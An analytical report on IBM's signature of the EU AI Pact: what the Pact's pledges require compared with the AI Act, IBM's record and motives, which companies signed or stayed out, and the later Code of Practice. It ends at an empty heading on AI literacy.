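# IBM and the EU AI Pact: what it pledged, why, and what followed

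## The AI Act and the text of the AI Pact's pledges

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme run by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Companies that sign its pledges promise to start preparing for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, before the law requires them to. More than a hundred companies, including IBM, signed on 25 September 2024. Their commitments depend on the duties in the law and on a three-page pledge text that restates some of those duties in softer terms.

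### The law behind the pledges

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, summarises the law as having four risk categories. The law bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements. The main duty for limited-risk systems is transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. Most applications carry even less risk. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and computer games among the uses that face minimal rules or none.

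Most of the pledges concern high-risk systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that must pass a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. A system listed in Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A company that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market.

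The law also divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with the tool is a deployer. A firm that builds such a tool and uses it to hire its own staff is both.

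The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of its duties applied immediately. Under the original timetable, in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, the bans on certain AI practices and the duty of AI literacy (the knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way) applied from 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, followed on 2 August 2025. Most other provisions, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products on 2 August 2027. Legislators have since moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

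### From the first proposal to the final text

In May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, reported that the two had agreed to work on a voluntary pact with all AI developers, since the law could take up to three years to apply in full. The sudden popularity of ChatGPT had made that wait look risky. Breton told members of the Parliament that an interim rulebook could contain the "broad outlines" of the law, and mentioned labels for AI systems as one possibility. Liboreiro noted that a voluntary scheme would inevitably have limited reach.

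The Commission unveiled the scheme in November 2023 at an assembly of the European AI Alliance, the consultancy Access Partnership reported in *European Commission unveils AI Pact* (2023). In its *AI Pact* call for interest, the Commission cited the transition period and the rapid spread of generative and general-purpose AI as reasons for the scheme. It offered participants visibility, credibility and a "first-mover advantage". Each company was to make a declaration of engagement detailing its current and planned actions, and could set out a schedule for doing more. A recital in the AI Act later encouraged providers of high-risk systems to comply early and voluntarily.

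More than 550 organisations responded, but the work then slowed. The Commission published further details on 6 May 2024, which the law firm Covington summarised in *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact* (2024). Officials also presented the Pact then as a way to curb misuse of AI before the European elections. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* on 8 July that the Commission had postponed its June and July workshops on a first draft without setting new dates. A draft appeared on 22 July. According to the law blog Privacy World (2024), organisations had until 21 August to comment, and a workshop was to follow on 4 September. The draft already had the final structure, with core commitments for everyone and separate lists for developers and deployers.

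Kroet (2024) reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* that some 700 companies had shown interest by 1 August. IBM's head of EU policy, Jean-Marc Leclerc, told Kroet that the aim was "a good idea considering future compliance efforts". The AI Office, the Commission body that helps implement the AI Act, revised the draft after the consultation, and the first companies signed three weeks after the planned workshop date.

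The European Commission's page about the Pact describes the two pillars of the finished scheme. Pillar I is a network for exchanging knowledge, open to companies, universities, charities and civil servants. Its members attend webinars on the AI Act and can share their internal policies. Pillar II consists of the pledges, and only companies that provide or deploy AI systems take part. Pillar I members need not pledge anything, so an organisation's claim to belong to the AI Pact means little until one knows which pillar it refers to.

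Between the call for interest and the final text, the scheme also became more uniform and less demanding. The Commission still describes the pledges as containing concrete actions and a timeline, but the text that companies sign requires neither. It is a standard list of pledges to choose from, and signatories can choose whether to explain to the public, "in general terms", how they intend to proceed. In May 2024 Covington described progress reports "on a regular basis", but the final text provides for only one.

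### The three core commitments

Under the final text, which the AI Office (2024) issued in September, every signatory agrees to make best efforts to meet, or contribute to, three commitments:

1. to adopt an AI governance strategy, both "to foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and to "work towards future compliance with the AI Act";
2. to map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems it provides or deploys "in areas that would be considered high-risk under the AI Act";
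3. to promote awareness and AI literacy among its staff and others who deal with AI systems on its behalf, taking into account their knowledge and training, the context of use and the people whom the systems affect.

The governance strategy is meant as much to increase the use of AI as to comply with the law. The text doesn't specify what the strategy must include, so companies with very different strategies can all claim to have met the commitment.

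The European Commission's press release on the signing, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), describes the mapping commitment as identifying systems "likely to be categorised as high-risk", but the pledge itself refers to systems in high-risk areas. On a plain reading, the pledge's wording covers more systems and is easier to apply, because a hiring tool with a narrow procedural function belongs on the map even if the exception in the law would free it from the high-risk rules. There was also a practical reason to avoid exact classification. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were not due until February 2026, so a company that drew up its map in late 2024 had to interpret the law alone.

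The pledge on AI literacy is weaker than the duty it anticipated. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted, required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", whereas signatories undertake only to "promote" it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since narrowed the gap by relaxing Article 4 to a duty to support the development of literacy. The press release also coupled the literacy commitment with "ensuring ethical and responsible AI development", which the pledge does not mention.

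### The seventeen additional commitments

Signatories may add any of seventeen further commitments, immediately or later. Ten are for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them. More than half of the first signatories took on at least some. The table groups all seventeen by subject, beside the AI Act duties they anticipate.

| Subject | Developers pledge to | Deployers pledge to | Duty in the AI Act |
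|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Set up processes to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; adopt policies and processes to mitigate risks | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of affected people | Risk management system (Article 9); fundamental rights impact assessment by certain deployers (Article 27) |
| Data quality | Develop policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | – | Data governance (Article 10) |
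| Logging | Build in logging features that make a system traceable | – | Automatic record-keeping (Article 12) |
| Information for deployers | Explain proper use, capabilities, limitations and risks | – | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Oversight by design (Article 14) and in use (Article 26) |
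| AI-generated content | Make generated content detectable, for example by watermarks; give deployers means to label content such as deepfakes; give them means to label text on matters of public interest | Label generated content such as deepfakes; label text on matters of public interest | Marking and disclosure (Article 50) |
| Affected people | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; explain adverse decisions | Transparency (Article 50); notice (Article 26); right to an explanation (Article 86) |
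| Workers | – | Inform affected workers and their representatives | Notice before use at work (Article 26) |

The pledges on risk, data and logging cover the same topics as the Act but omit most of its detail. Article 9 requires a continuous risk management process throughout a system's life, with tests against metrics fixed in advance and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories promise processes and policies, but no tests or thresholds. Article 10 requires an examination for bias and data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, whereas the pledge is to have policies aimed at "high-quality" data. Article 12 requires logging for every high-risk system, while signatories may choose to build it into "all or certain AI systems".

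The two oversight pledges are similarly brief. Under Article 14, the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose supervisors with the competence, training and authority for the job. In both pledges, companies commit only to implement "concrete measures". These pledges do at least apply to high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines. Many of the others refer to "relevant AI systems", which the AI Office left undefined, so each company decides which of its systems count.

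The commitments on AI-generated content come closest to the law. Developers pledge to make the output of generative systems detectable through technical means such as watermarks and metadata. The law is stricter about the quality of these marks, which must be machine-readable, effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, according to the European Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Deployers pledge to label deepfakes (generated or manipulated images, audio or video that a person would wrongly take to be authentic). They also pledge to label generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

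For people affected by AI decisions, the pledges go further than the law in some respects. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers decisions that rest on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The pledge on explanations covers any adverse decision that a relevant system has prepared, recommended or taken, and the company is to offer the explanation without being asked. A deployer that signs also promises to tell people when they are dealing with AI, although Article 50 places that duty on providers. However, the pledges do not give affected people a right. They are also looser on timing for workers, since Article 26 requires employers to inform them before the system goes into use.

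Several of the AI Act's duties have no counterpart among the seventeen pledges. The Act requires technical documentation that lets authorities check a high-risk system, a formal conformity assessment, and the reporting of serious incidents, and deployers must keep logs for at least six months. These are largely the parts of the law that let outsiders verify compliance. A company could keep every pledge and still have much of this work left to do.

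### What a signature binds a company to

The Commission states that the pledges impose no legal obligations on participants, and the text provides for no penalty or audit. Whittaker, in *EU AI Pact*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, nonetheless considered the commitments relevant to companies that had not signed, because they reflect ways of complying with the law. That is fair if companies treat the list as a starting point, since it omits much of the law.

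The wording softens the commitments further. "Best efforts", in its ordinary sense, is a promise to try, so a company that works seriously at a commitment and falls short has still kept its word. A company whose place in the supply chain prevents it from meeting a commitment may promise to "contribute" instead. The additional commitments apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible", and only the signatory judges what is relevant or feasible. There is a reasonable case for this caution, because in 2024 companies were preparing for rules whose technical standards did not yet exist. Legislators later cited the delay in those standards when they amended the AI Act. But with this wording, an outsider can hardly ever show that a signatory has broken a pledge.

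The pledges largely exclude general-purpose AI models. A footnote keeps the requirements on these models out of the Pact's commitments and leaves them mostly to codes of practice, the first of which appeared in July 2025. The exclusion is odd, since ChatGPT was what made the scheme urgent. A company that builds such models could sign in September 2024 without promising anything about how it trains or tests them, although the pledges on watermarks and labels do cover generative systems built on them.

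Each pledge runs from the day a company submits it until the corresponding provision of the AI Act applies. For the first signatories, the literacy commitment lasted just over four months, until 2 February 2025. The high-risk commitments were to end in August 2026 or August 2027, but the text sets no calendar date, so the postponement of the high-risk rules has prolonged them.

Signatories also agree that the AI Office may publish the list of commitments each company intends to meet, and that the company will report on the outcome twelve months after publication. The text does not prescribe a format, indicators or supporting evidence for that report, or require the AI Office to publish it. The Office had received 105 reports by 15 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025).

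## IBM's signature in September 2024 and its reasons

IBM announced its signature on the day of the ceremony, 25 September 2024, in a statement by Jean-Marc Leclerc, its director of EU affairs. The statement covers the same topics as the Pact's three core commitments and mentions none of the seventeen additional ones.

### IBM's statement beside the core commitments

IBM's pledges on governance and on mapping high-risk systems follow the core commitments, but it went further on AI literacy. The EU AI Office's pledge text (2024) covers a signatory's staff "and other persons dealing with AI systems on their behalf", which would include contractors. Leclerc added IBM's clients to this group. A bank that buys an IBM tool to screen job applicants is acting on its own behalf, so the text would not have required IBM to teach the bank's recruiters about AI.

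Including clients makes practical sense because IBM sells largely to businesses and public bodies, which then become deployers with duties of their own, such as human oversight. A client that misunderstands a tool can misuse it even if IBM has trained its own engineers carefully. Teaching clients about AI is also close to selling to them, which matters when judging IBM's motives.

The mapping commitment resembles advice IBM was already giving. In IBM's *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books*, a post from May 2024, Leclerc and Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy and trust officer, told clients to start preparing at once. They advised clients to make a comprehensive inventory of their AI applications, then assess the risks to work out which duties applied. The pledge is only to map systems in high-risk areas, but a company can hardly do that without first finding out what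 AI it has.

### The missing list of additional commitments

Neither IBM nor the AI Office appears to have published which additional commitments IBM made, or whether it made any. The European Commission lists IBM among more than 230 signatories on its page about the Pact, but gives no individual commitments for any of them. Every signatory consented to publication, so confidentiality doesn't explain why the commitments are missing. The Commission also describes the progress event of 15 December 2025 as taking place twelve months after "the publication of their commitments". That suggests it published something in December 2024, but the page shows only company names.

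The Commission states that more than half of the signatories made additional commitments, but this doesn't show whether IBM did. The figure is also imprecise because the Commission describes it in two ways. Its main page links the figure to pledges on matters such as human oversight, risk mitigation and deepfakes. In the Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, "more than 50%" of signatories went beyond the core pledges by contributing to a collection of literacy practices, helping start-ups, or adapting tools and processes built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. None of those activities is among the seventeen commitments.

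Some of the Pact's additional commitments would have been easy for IBM to accept. It had argued for years that companies should tell people when they are dealing with AI and explain decisions with significant consequences, and the Pact has pledges on both. But IBM could still have declined to promise early compliance with rules it supported. Signatories could also add commitments later, so even a complete list from September 2024 might now be out of date.

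### How long IBM had supported the Act

Leclerc linked the Pact to best practice for high-risk AI and to creating the conditions for later compliance, and cited IBM's long-standing support for the AI Act. The first two reasons are close to the Commission's own case for the Pact. IBM's policy papers largely bear out the claim of long-standing support.

*Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (IBM, 2023), first published in January 2020, called for binding policy on AI more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Leclerc wrote it with Ryan Hagemann, his counterpart in Washington. Under their scheme, a company's duties would depend on the potential harm of an AI system's intended use, how automated the system was and how heavily its users relied on it. The paper also distinguished "providers" from "owners" of AI systems, much as the Act distinguishes providers from deployers.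 Each company would appoint a lead official for AI ethics, assess its systems for risk, disclose their purpose, explain significant decisions and test for bias. For high-risk uses, the assessments would have to be detailed, auditable and kept for a minimum period.

Some of what IBM asked governments to require went beyond the Pact's core commitments, which do not mention audits, explanations or tests for bias. In other respects IBM wanted a lighter law than the one the EU adopted. Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments could encourage bias testing through shared standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They also suggested some protection from liability for companies that followed recognised standards.

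When the Commission published its draft, IBM (2021) welcomed the risk-based approach in its *Submission to the European Commission on the Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*. It backed the proposed bans and the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. Then it asked for substantial changes:

- The definition of an AI system should exclude general-purpose tools that customers use as building blocks, and suppliers of such tools, of pre-trained models and of data should not count as providers.
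- The high-risk category should cover only some uses of AI in employment, because IBM thought that a blanket classification would stifle innovation.
- Training data should meet industry standards for vetting, since the draft's demand for data "free of errors" was impossible to satisfy.
- Regulators should lose the proposed power to request source code, which IBM considered a threat to trade secrets and unnecessary for supervision.
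- Companies and inspection bodies should have more than 24 months to prepare.

IBM also objected to a requirement that users be able to "fully understand" a high-risk system, arguing that no developer can guarantee what a user will understand. This objection and the one about error-free data are fair points about drafting, but the request on general-purpose tools mattered more to IBM's business. The company told the Commission that many of its products were general-purpose tools that customers used to build and train their own systems. IBM understood the draft to intend that a customer who turned such a tool into a high-risk system should carry the high-risk duties. It agreed with this and wanted the law to state it explicitly.

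The final Act meets several of these requests at least partly, by softening the wording on errors in data and exempting some hiring tools. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since granted the longer preparation time. Many others also lobbied on the draft, so IBM's influence on these changes is hard to judge. "Long-standing support" accurately describes IBM's position on regulating AI by risk, but it leaves out considerable disagreement over the Act's detailed duties.

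By 2024 the public disagreement had largely ended. On 13 March, when the European Parliament approved the Act, IBM (2024) applauded the vote in a press release and called the law a "much-needed framework" for transparency, accountability and human oversight. Montgomery praised it as "comprehensive, smart AI legislation". Ana Paula Assis, who runs IBM's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, made the business case in an article that Kaye posted as *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*. Assis acknowledged that companies would have to spend more at first, but argued that the Act would give them certainty and clear limits for planning their use of AI.

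On 9 September 2024, just over two weeks before it signed the Pact, IBM set out a policy agenda for the EU's new five-year political term. *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024) urged the EU to make the existing law work before adding more. Leclerc (2024) made the same point in *IBM unveils new Digital Policy Agenda for EU policymakers*, writing that "the focus should be on ensuring it works in practice". The agenda also asked the EU to promote risk-based rules abroad and to embrace open AI ecosystems, in which developers share models, tools and research. It said authorities should "actively support companies in their compliance efforts" as well as enforce the Act.

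The Pact suited much of this agenda. It offered companies help with compliance and, through the AI Office's workshops, regular contact with the officials implementing the law. IBM had asked for such contact in the agenda, writing that AI companies like itself "should be closely associated" with the work of the AI Office and national authorities. This access may well have been part of the Pact's appeal, although Leclerc did not list it among the reasons for signing.

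### The commercial interest

IBM also sells software for complying with the AI Act. Organisations use its watsonx.governance platform, released in 2023, to manage and monitor their AI systems. The September agenda presents the product under the heading "Support compliance", immediately before it calls on authorities to help companies comply. In IBM's March press release on the Parliament's vote, Montgomery had already offered watsonx.governance to clients who needed to comply with the Act. Assis was more direct in IBM's *AI will change the world*, written shortly after the vote, describing how hard companies find it to navigate AI regulation around the world and adding, "That's why we released watsonx.governance".

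IBM says that it built the product to meet demand created by regulation, but it has not said that it signed the Pact to sell more of it. That motive is an interpretation, though there are reasons to find it plausible. A company that prepares early, as the Pact encourages, may start looking for compliance software sooner, and a signature lets IBM tell those buyers that it is doing the same work itself. IBM makes a similar argument in *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board* (2024), where it describes its internal governance programme as "a living lab for our trusted solutions" because the programme runs on IBM's own technology. IBM also used its ethics board's white paper on the risks of generative AI to develop a catalogue of more than 60 risks. Watsonx.governance now includes the catalogue, with a questionnaire that identifies the risks relevant to a client's project.

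IBM's 2021 submission also points to a commercial interest. If customers who build high-risk systems with IBM's tools carry most of the legal duties, IBM has fewer duties itself and more customers who need help with theirs. In making the request, IBM argued instead that responsibility should fall on whoever decides what a system is for, which is a defensible principle whatever IBM gains from it.

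Commercial interest only partly explains the signature, however. IBM called for risk-based regulation more than three years before it released watsonx.governance, so that product cannot have been the original motive, although by 2021 IBM already offered tools in Watson Studio for managing the fairness and robustness of AI models. Signing also did not set IBM apart from its competitors, since more than a hundred companies signed on the same day. In any case, a commercial motive would not make the pledge insincere. A company that sells compliance software has an unusually strong reason to manage its own AI responsibly, because a public failure would put off potential clients.

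### Whether IBM pledged anything new

Leclerc wrote that the commitments built on work IBM had been doing for years. A sceptic could read this as an admission that IBM had promised to do what it was already doing, and much of the evidence for that reading comes from IBM's own account of its ethics board.

IBM appointed a global leader for AI ethics in 2015 and set up its ethics board in 2019. A committee of its most senior executives oversees the board, and each business unit has staff called focal points who review proposed uses of AI and refer difficult cases upwards. They consider what data a system uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. IBM also expanded its privacy programme to cover AI, and the programme maintains a baseline of principles common to AI regulations and voluntary commitments. These measures amount to an AI governance strategy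 in the ordinary sense. The literacy pledge also had a precedent, since all IBM employees take required annual training in AI ethics. By the end of 2023 the company had also trained more than 600 technology suppliers in technology ethics, towards a goal of 1,000 by 2025, which is more exact than anything in the Pact.

The objection is weaker on mapping. IBM's reviewers look for ethical risks in individual projects, while the pledge requires an overview of all systems in the areas the Act treats as high-risk. Thorough reviews would make that overview easier to produce but would not replace it. In its account of the board, published in November 2024, two months after signing, IBM mentions neither such an overview nor the Pact. IBM may already have had one and seen no need to discuss it. If it had none, mapping is the core commitment most likely to have created new work.

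Signing added a promise to a public authority and a duty to report, even where IBM was already doing the work. Before signing, IBM could have cut back its training or reviews without breaking a promise to the European Commission. IBM was probably not unusual in building on existing work. The Commission found in December 2025 that signatories had frequently adapted existing tools and data protection processes to the Act. The Pact also asks signatories to share good practice, and companies with established programmes have more to share.

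The strength of this reply depends on whether outsiders can see the results. The promise is public, at least for the core commitments, but it is worded so loosely that IBM could hardly break it. The report could have made up for that by showing what IBM had changed since signing, but the Commission has published only combined findings from signatories' reports, which contain no information about IBM in particular.

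## Companies that signed and companies that stayed out

IBM and more than a hundred other companies signed the pledges, but several of the best-known technology companies did not. Most of the absent companies gave no reason, and two of them later signed a more demanding code, although the press had treated the absences as a snub to the EU.

### The first signatories

Counts of the first signatories vary slightly. Stieffatre, in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, gave 115. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gave 116 and noted that the Commission was still adding names. The signatories included Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, SAP, Salesforce, Adobe and Cisco, according to ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* (2024).

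Among the signatories, IBM most resembles SAP and Salesforce, which also sell software to other organisations. Their customers, as deployers, have reason to ask how a supplier is preparing for the law. But the European Commission's current list of signatories also includes companies that mainly use AI, such as the insurer Allianz and the carmaker Porsche. Others on the list earn money from compliance, such as the consultancy PwC, the certification company DEKRA and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. IBM's commercial interest in the AI Act was therefore not unusual among signatories.

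Other signatories gave general reasons for signing. In *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*, Kroet (2024) quoted Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of European policy, as saying that the Pact's priorities aligned with the company's mission. Snap said much the same about its values. OpenAI was more exact about what it had promised than IBM, which left open the question of its additional commitments. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had signed up to "the three core commitments" and set them out in full, without mentioning any others.

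### The absent companies

Press reports named eight prominent companies as missing: Meta, Apple, Anthropic, Mistral, Nvidia, TikTok, X and Spotify. Only Meta clearly explained its decision. The day before the ceremony, a spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules and was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time", according to Varghese's *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law*. Meta added that it might join later. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* carried a longer version of the statement, in which Meta also warned that the EU could "miss out on this once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation.

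Meta's stated reason doesn't explain much, because the Pact's core commitments are themselves compliance work. A company already preparing for the Act might still have seen little benefit in promising the AI Office a report on that work. Meta was also openly at odds with European regulators. Less than a week earlier, it had joined Spotify and others in an open letter calling EU decisions on data privacy and AI "fragmented and inconsistent", according to AFP's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024). In July it had delayed its next models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. These disputes may have influenced its decision to stay out of the Pact, but Meta did not cite them.

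Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* suggested a technical reason for Meta's decision not to sign. Meta's Llama models have open-source features, so other developers can adapt them with little control from Meta, which could make their risks harder to map. This explanation is not very convincing, because the mapping pledge covers only a signatory's own systems, and IBM signed even though it also releases its main models openly.

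Apple's position is less clear. Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, citing Politico, said that Apple was working directly with the EU authorities. 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU* connected a similar remark, that Apple was "engaged" with regulators, to its efforts to bring Apple Intelligence to European users. Apple may therefore have been referring to the product launch rather than the Pact.

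For the other six, the coverage contains no reason from the company itself:

- **Mistral**, the French model developer, confirmed through a spokesperson that it would not sign, Bloomberg reported. ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, recalled that Mistral had been among the AI Act's fiercest critics.
- **X** appears in Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, as one of several companies "sceptical" of the EU's AI laws, but the description is Bustamante's. X, then called Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023.
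- **Spotify** had signed the open letter with Meta, which was about EU policy in general.
- **Anthropic, Nvidia and TikTok** were simply missing from the list.

The Commission played down the absences. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, urged all companies to sign but added that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions", Bustamante reported. The Commission also pointed out that companies would eventually have to do the work anyway, according to *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* (Morucci, 2024). Morucci thought the absence of the giants did "not bode well for the effectiveness of European standards". That seems too gloomy, since the AI Act binds companies whether or not they signed the Pact.

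A spokesperson had told Kroet that the list would grow, and by July 2026 it had roughly doubled, but it still included none of the eight. Far more companies also stayed out than the headlines implied. The first signatories numbered only about a sixth of the 700 companies that had shown interest. In December 2025 the European Commission counted 3,265 companies and organisations in the Pact as a whole, so roughly 7% had made pledges. Some of the rest were universities and other bodies that the pledges were never meant for, but many companies evidently wanted to attend the webinars without making pledges.

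### The Code of Practice

Model developers had a second decision to make in July 2025, when the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models that they could choose to sign. The Code has a different legal effect from the Pact. It also covers the models that AI systems are built on, including how developers document them, what data they train them on and how they control the most serious risks, whereas the Pact's pledges deal mostly with AI systems in particular uses.

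According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters correspond to duties that Article 53 of the AI Act places on all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A developer that declines to sign must meet the same legal duties and demonstrate compliance by other means.

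Signing the Code therefore has a legal use that signing the Pact lacks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Code signatories also accept much more exact requirements than Pact signatories do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must keep model documentation for ten years and give companies that build on a model the information they need within 14 days. Developers of the most advanced models must report some serious incidents within two days. The Commission could enforce the rules behind the Code from 2 August 2026.

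IBM was among the first 26 signatories, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's list shrank from 28 names in April 2026 to 21 in the September version, but all the large companies remain. The table compares the September list with the Pact's list of July 2026.

| Company | AI Pact | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
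| SAP, Salesforce | Signed | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Mistral | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | Not listed | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Not listed | Refused |
| Apple, Nvidia, TikTok, X, Spotify | Not listed | Not listed |

The Code is for companies that supply general-purpose models, so Spotify's absence, for example, reveals little. Meta does supply such models, and this time it objected to the contents. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He also argued that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the businesses that build on them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, likewise criticized the chapters it didn't sign as "overreach",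 TechInformed reported.

Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. For instance, the Code asks developers of the most advanced models to give enough independent evaluators free access to those models, while Article 55 requires evaluations but doesn't mention such access. However, Meta could have signed only part of the Code, as xAI did.

The Code probably requires less of IBM than of Anthropic or OpenAI. Its documentation commitments do not apply to free and open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and IBM's openly released Granite models probably used far fewer. For those models, IBM's main work under the Code is likely to concern copyright.

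### Two readings of a signature

Treating a Pact signature as a sign that a company is willing to comply with the law fits the five large companies that signed both instruments and Meta, which signed neither, but not Anthropic or Mistral. Those two skipped the Pact, a loosely worded pledge, and then signed the Code, which has deadlines and detailed requirements. They probably would not have signed the Code if they were unwilling to comply.

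In September 2024 most of the AI Act's duties were almost two years away, but by July 2025 the rules for models were only weeks away, and the Code offered the simplest way to comply. Anthropic and Mistral may have been willing to comply once they had to, but not to promise anything earlier. Signing the Pact shows that a company was ready to make an early public promise, but not signing doesn't show that it meant to resist the law.

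A company could sign without supporting the law. In July 2025, Airbus, which had signed the Pact, and Mistral, which was about to sign the Code, joined an open letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. The letter did not contradict either signature, because a company can prepare for a law while asking for more time.

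The other reading is that a company's choice mainly reflected its business and its relations with Brussels. This fits IBM well, since it sells to organisations that the Act will regulate and had asked for close contact with the AI Office. It also fits Meta, a consumer company in dispute with European regulators. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a lawyer at Linklaters, told Bloomberg that signatories would "build trust among customers, investors, and regulators", while holdouts might face peer pressure. That trust is worth more to a company whose customers check their suppliers carefully.

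There are exceptions here too. Google signed, although it has a large consumer business and the Commission has fined it billions of euros in competition cases. Snap, also a consumer company, signed as well, but Nvidia did not, even though it sells mainly to other businesses. The nature of the business also helps explain why Anthropic and Mistral stayed out, because their core activity is developing models, which the Pact largely left out. Neither company has given this as its reason, however. Overall, the second reading fits better, but it remains only plausible because so many companies have not explained their decisions.

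### Signatures and conduct

Signing the Pact might change how a company behaves, whatever its motive, but nobody has published scores for how well individual companies kept their pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar set of promises that 16 companies made in the United States. It divides their eight commitments, on matters such as safety testing and security, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

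The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Meta 67%, IBM 53% and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, 13%. All had signed the same commitments, so signing alone did little to predict a company's score. Anthropic and Meta, both absent from the Pact, did better than IBM. However, the scores measure public evidence, which the companies had mostly not promised to publish. Some indicators were also a poor fit for IBM. It scored zero on protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but it has less to protect because it gives away the weights of its main models.

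*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators of openness. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's three editions, against an average of about 41. It met every indicator on how it built its model and was the only company to disclose its licensed data sources. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher on average than other companies, but two of them, Mistral and xAI (which had signed one chapter), were in the bottom group, below Meta. The type of business mattered more. Companies focused on business customers were considerably more open than the rest and took the top three places. Effort also affected the results, as companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers, including IBM, scored considerably higher.

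*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, later found an even smaller difference between Code signatories and others. It rated the documentation of 39 models, and those from signatories averaged 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the others. The signatories documented use and deployment better but disclosed less about training data and energy, plausibly because more of the other models had open weights.

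## What IBM and the Commission have reported since

IBM has published more about AI literacy than about the other two core commitments. It has described its governance bodies at length but disclosed little about which of its systems fall in high-risk areas. The Commission has reported only on the signatories as a group, and the EU has since changed the law they were preparing for.

### AI literacy

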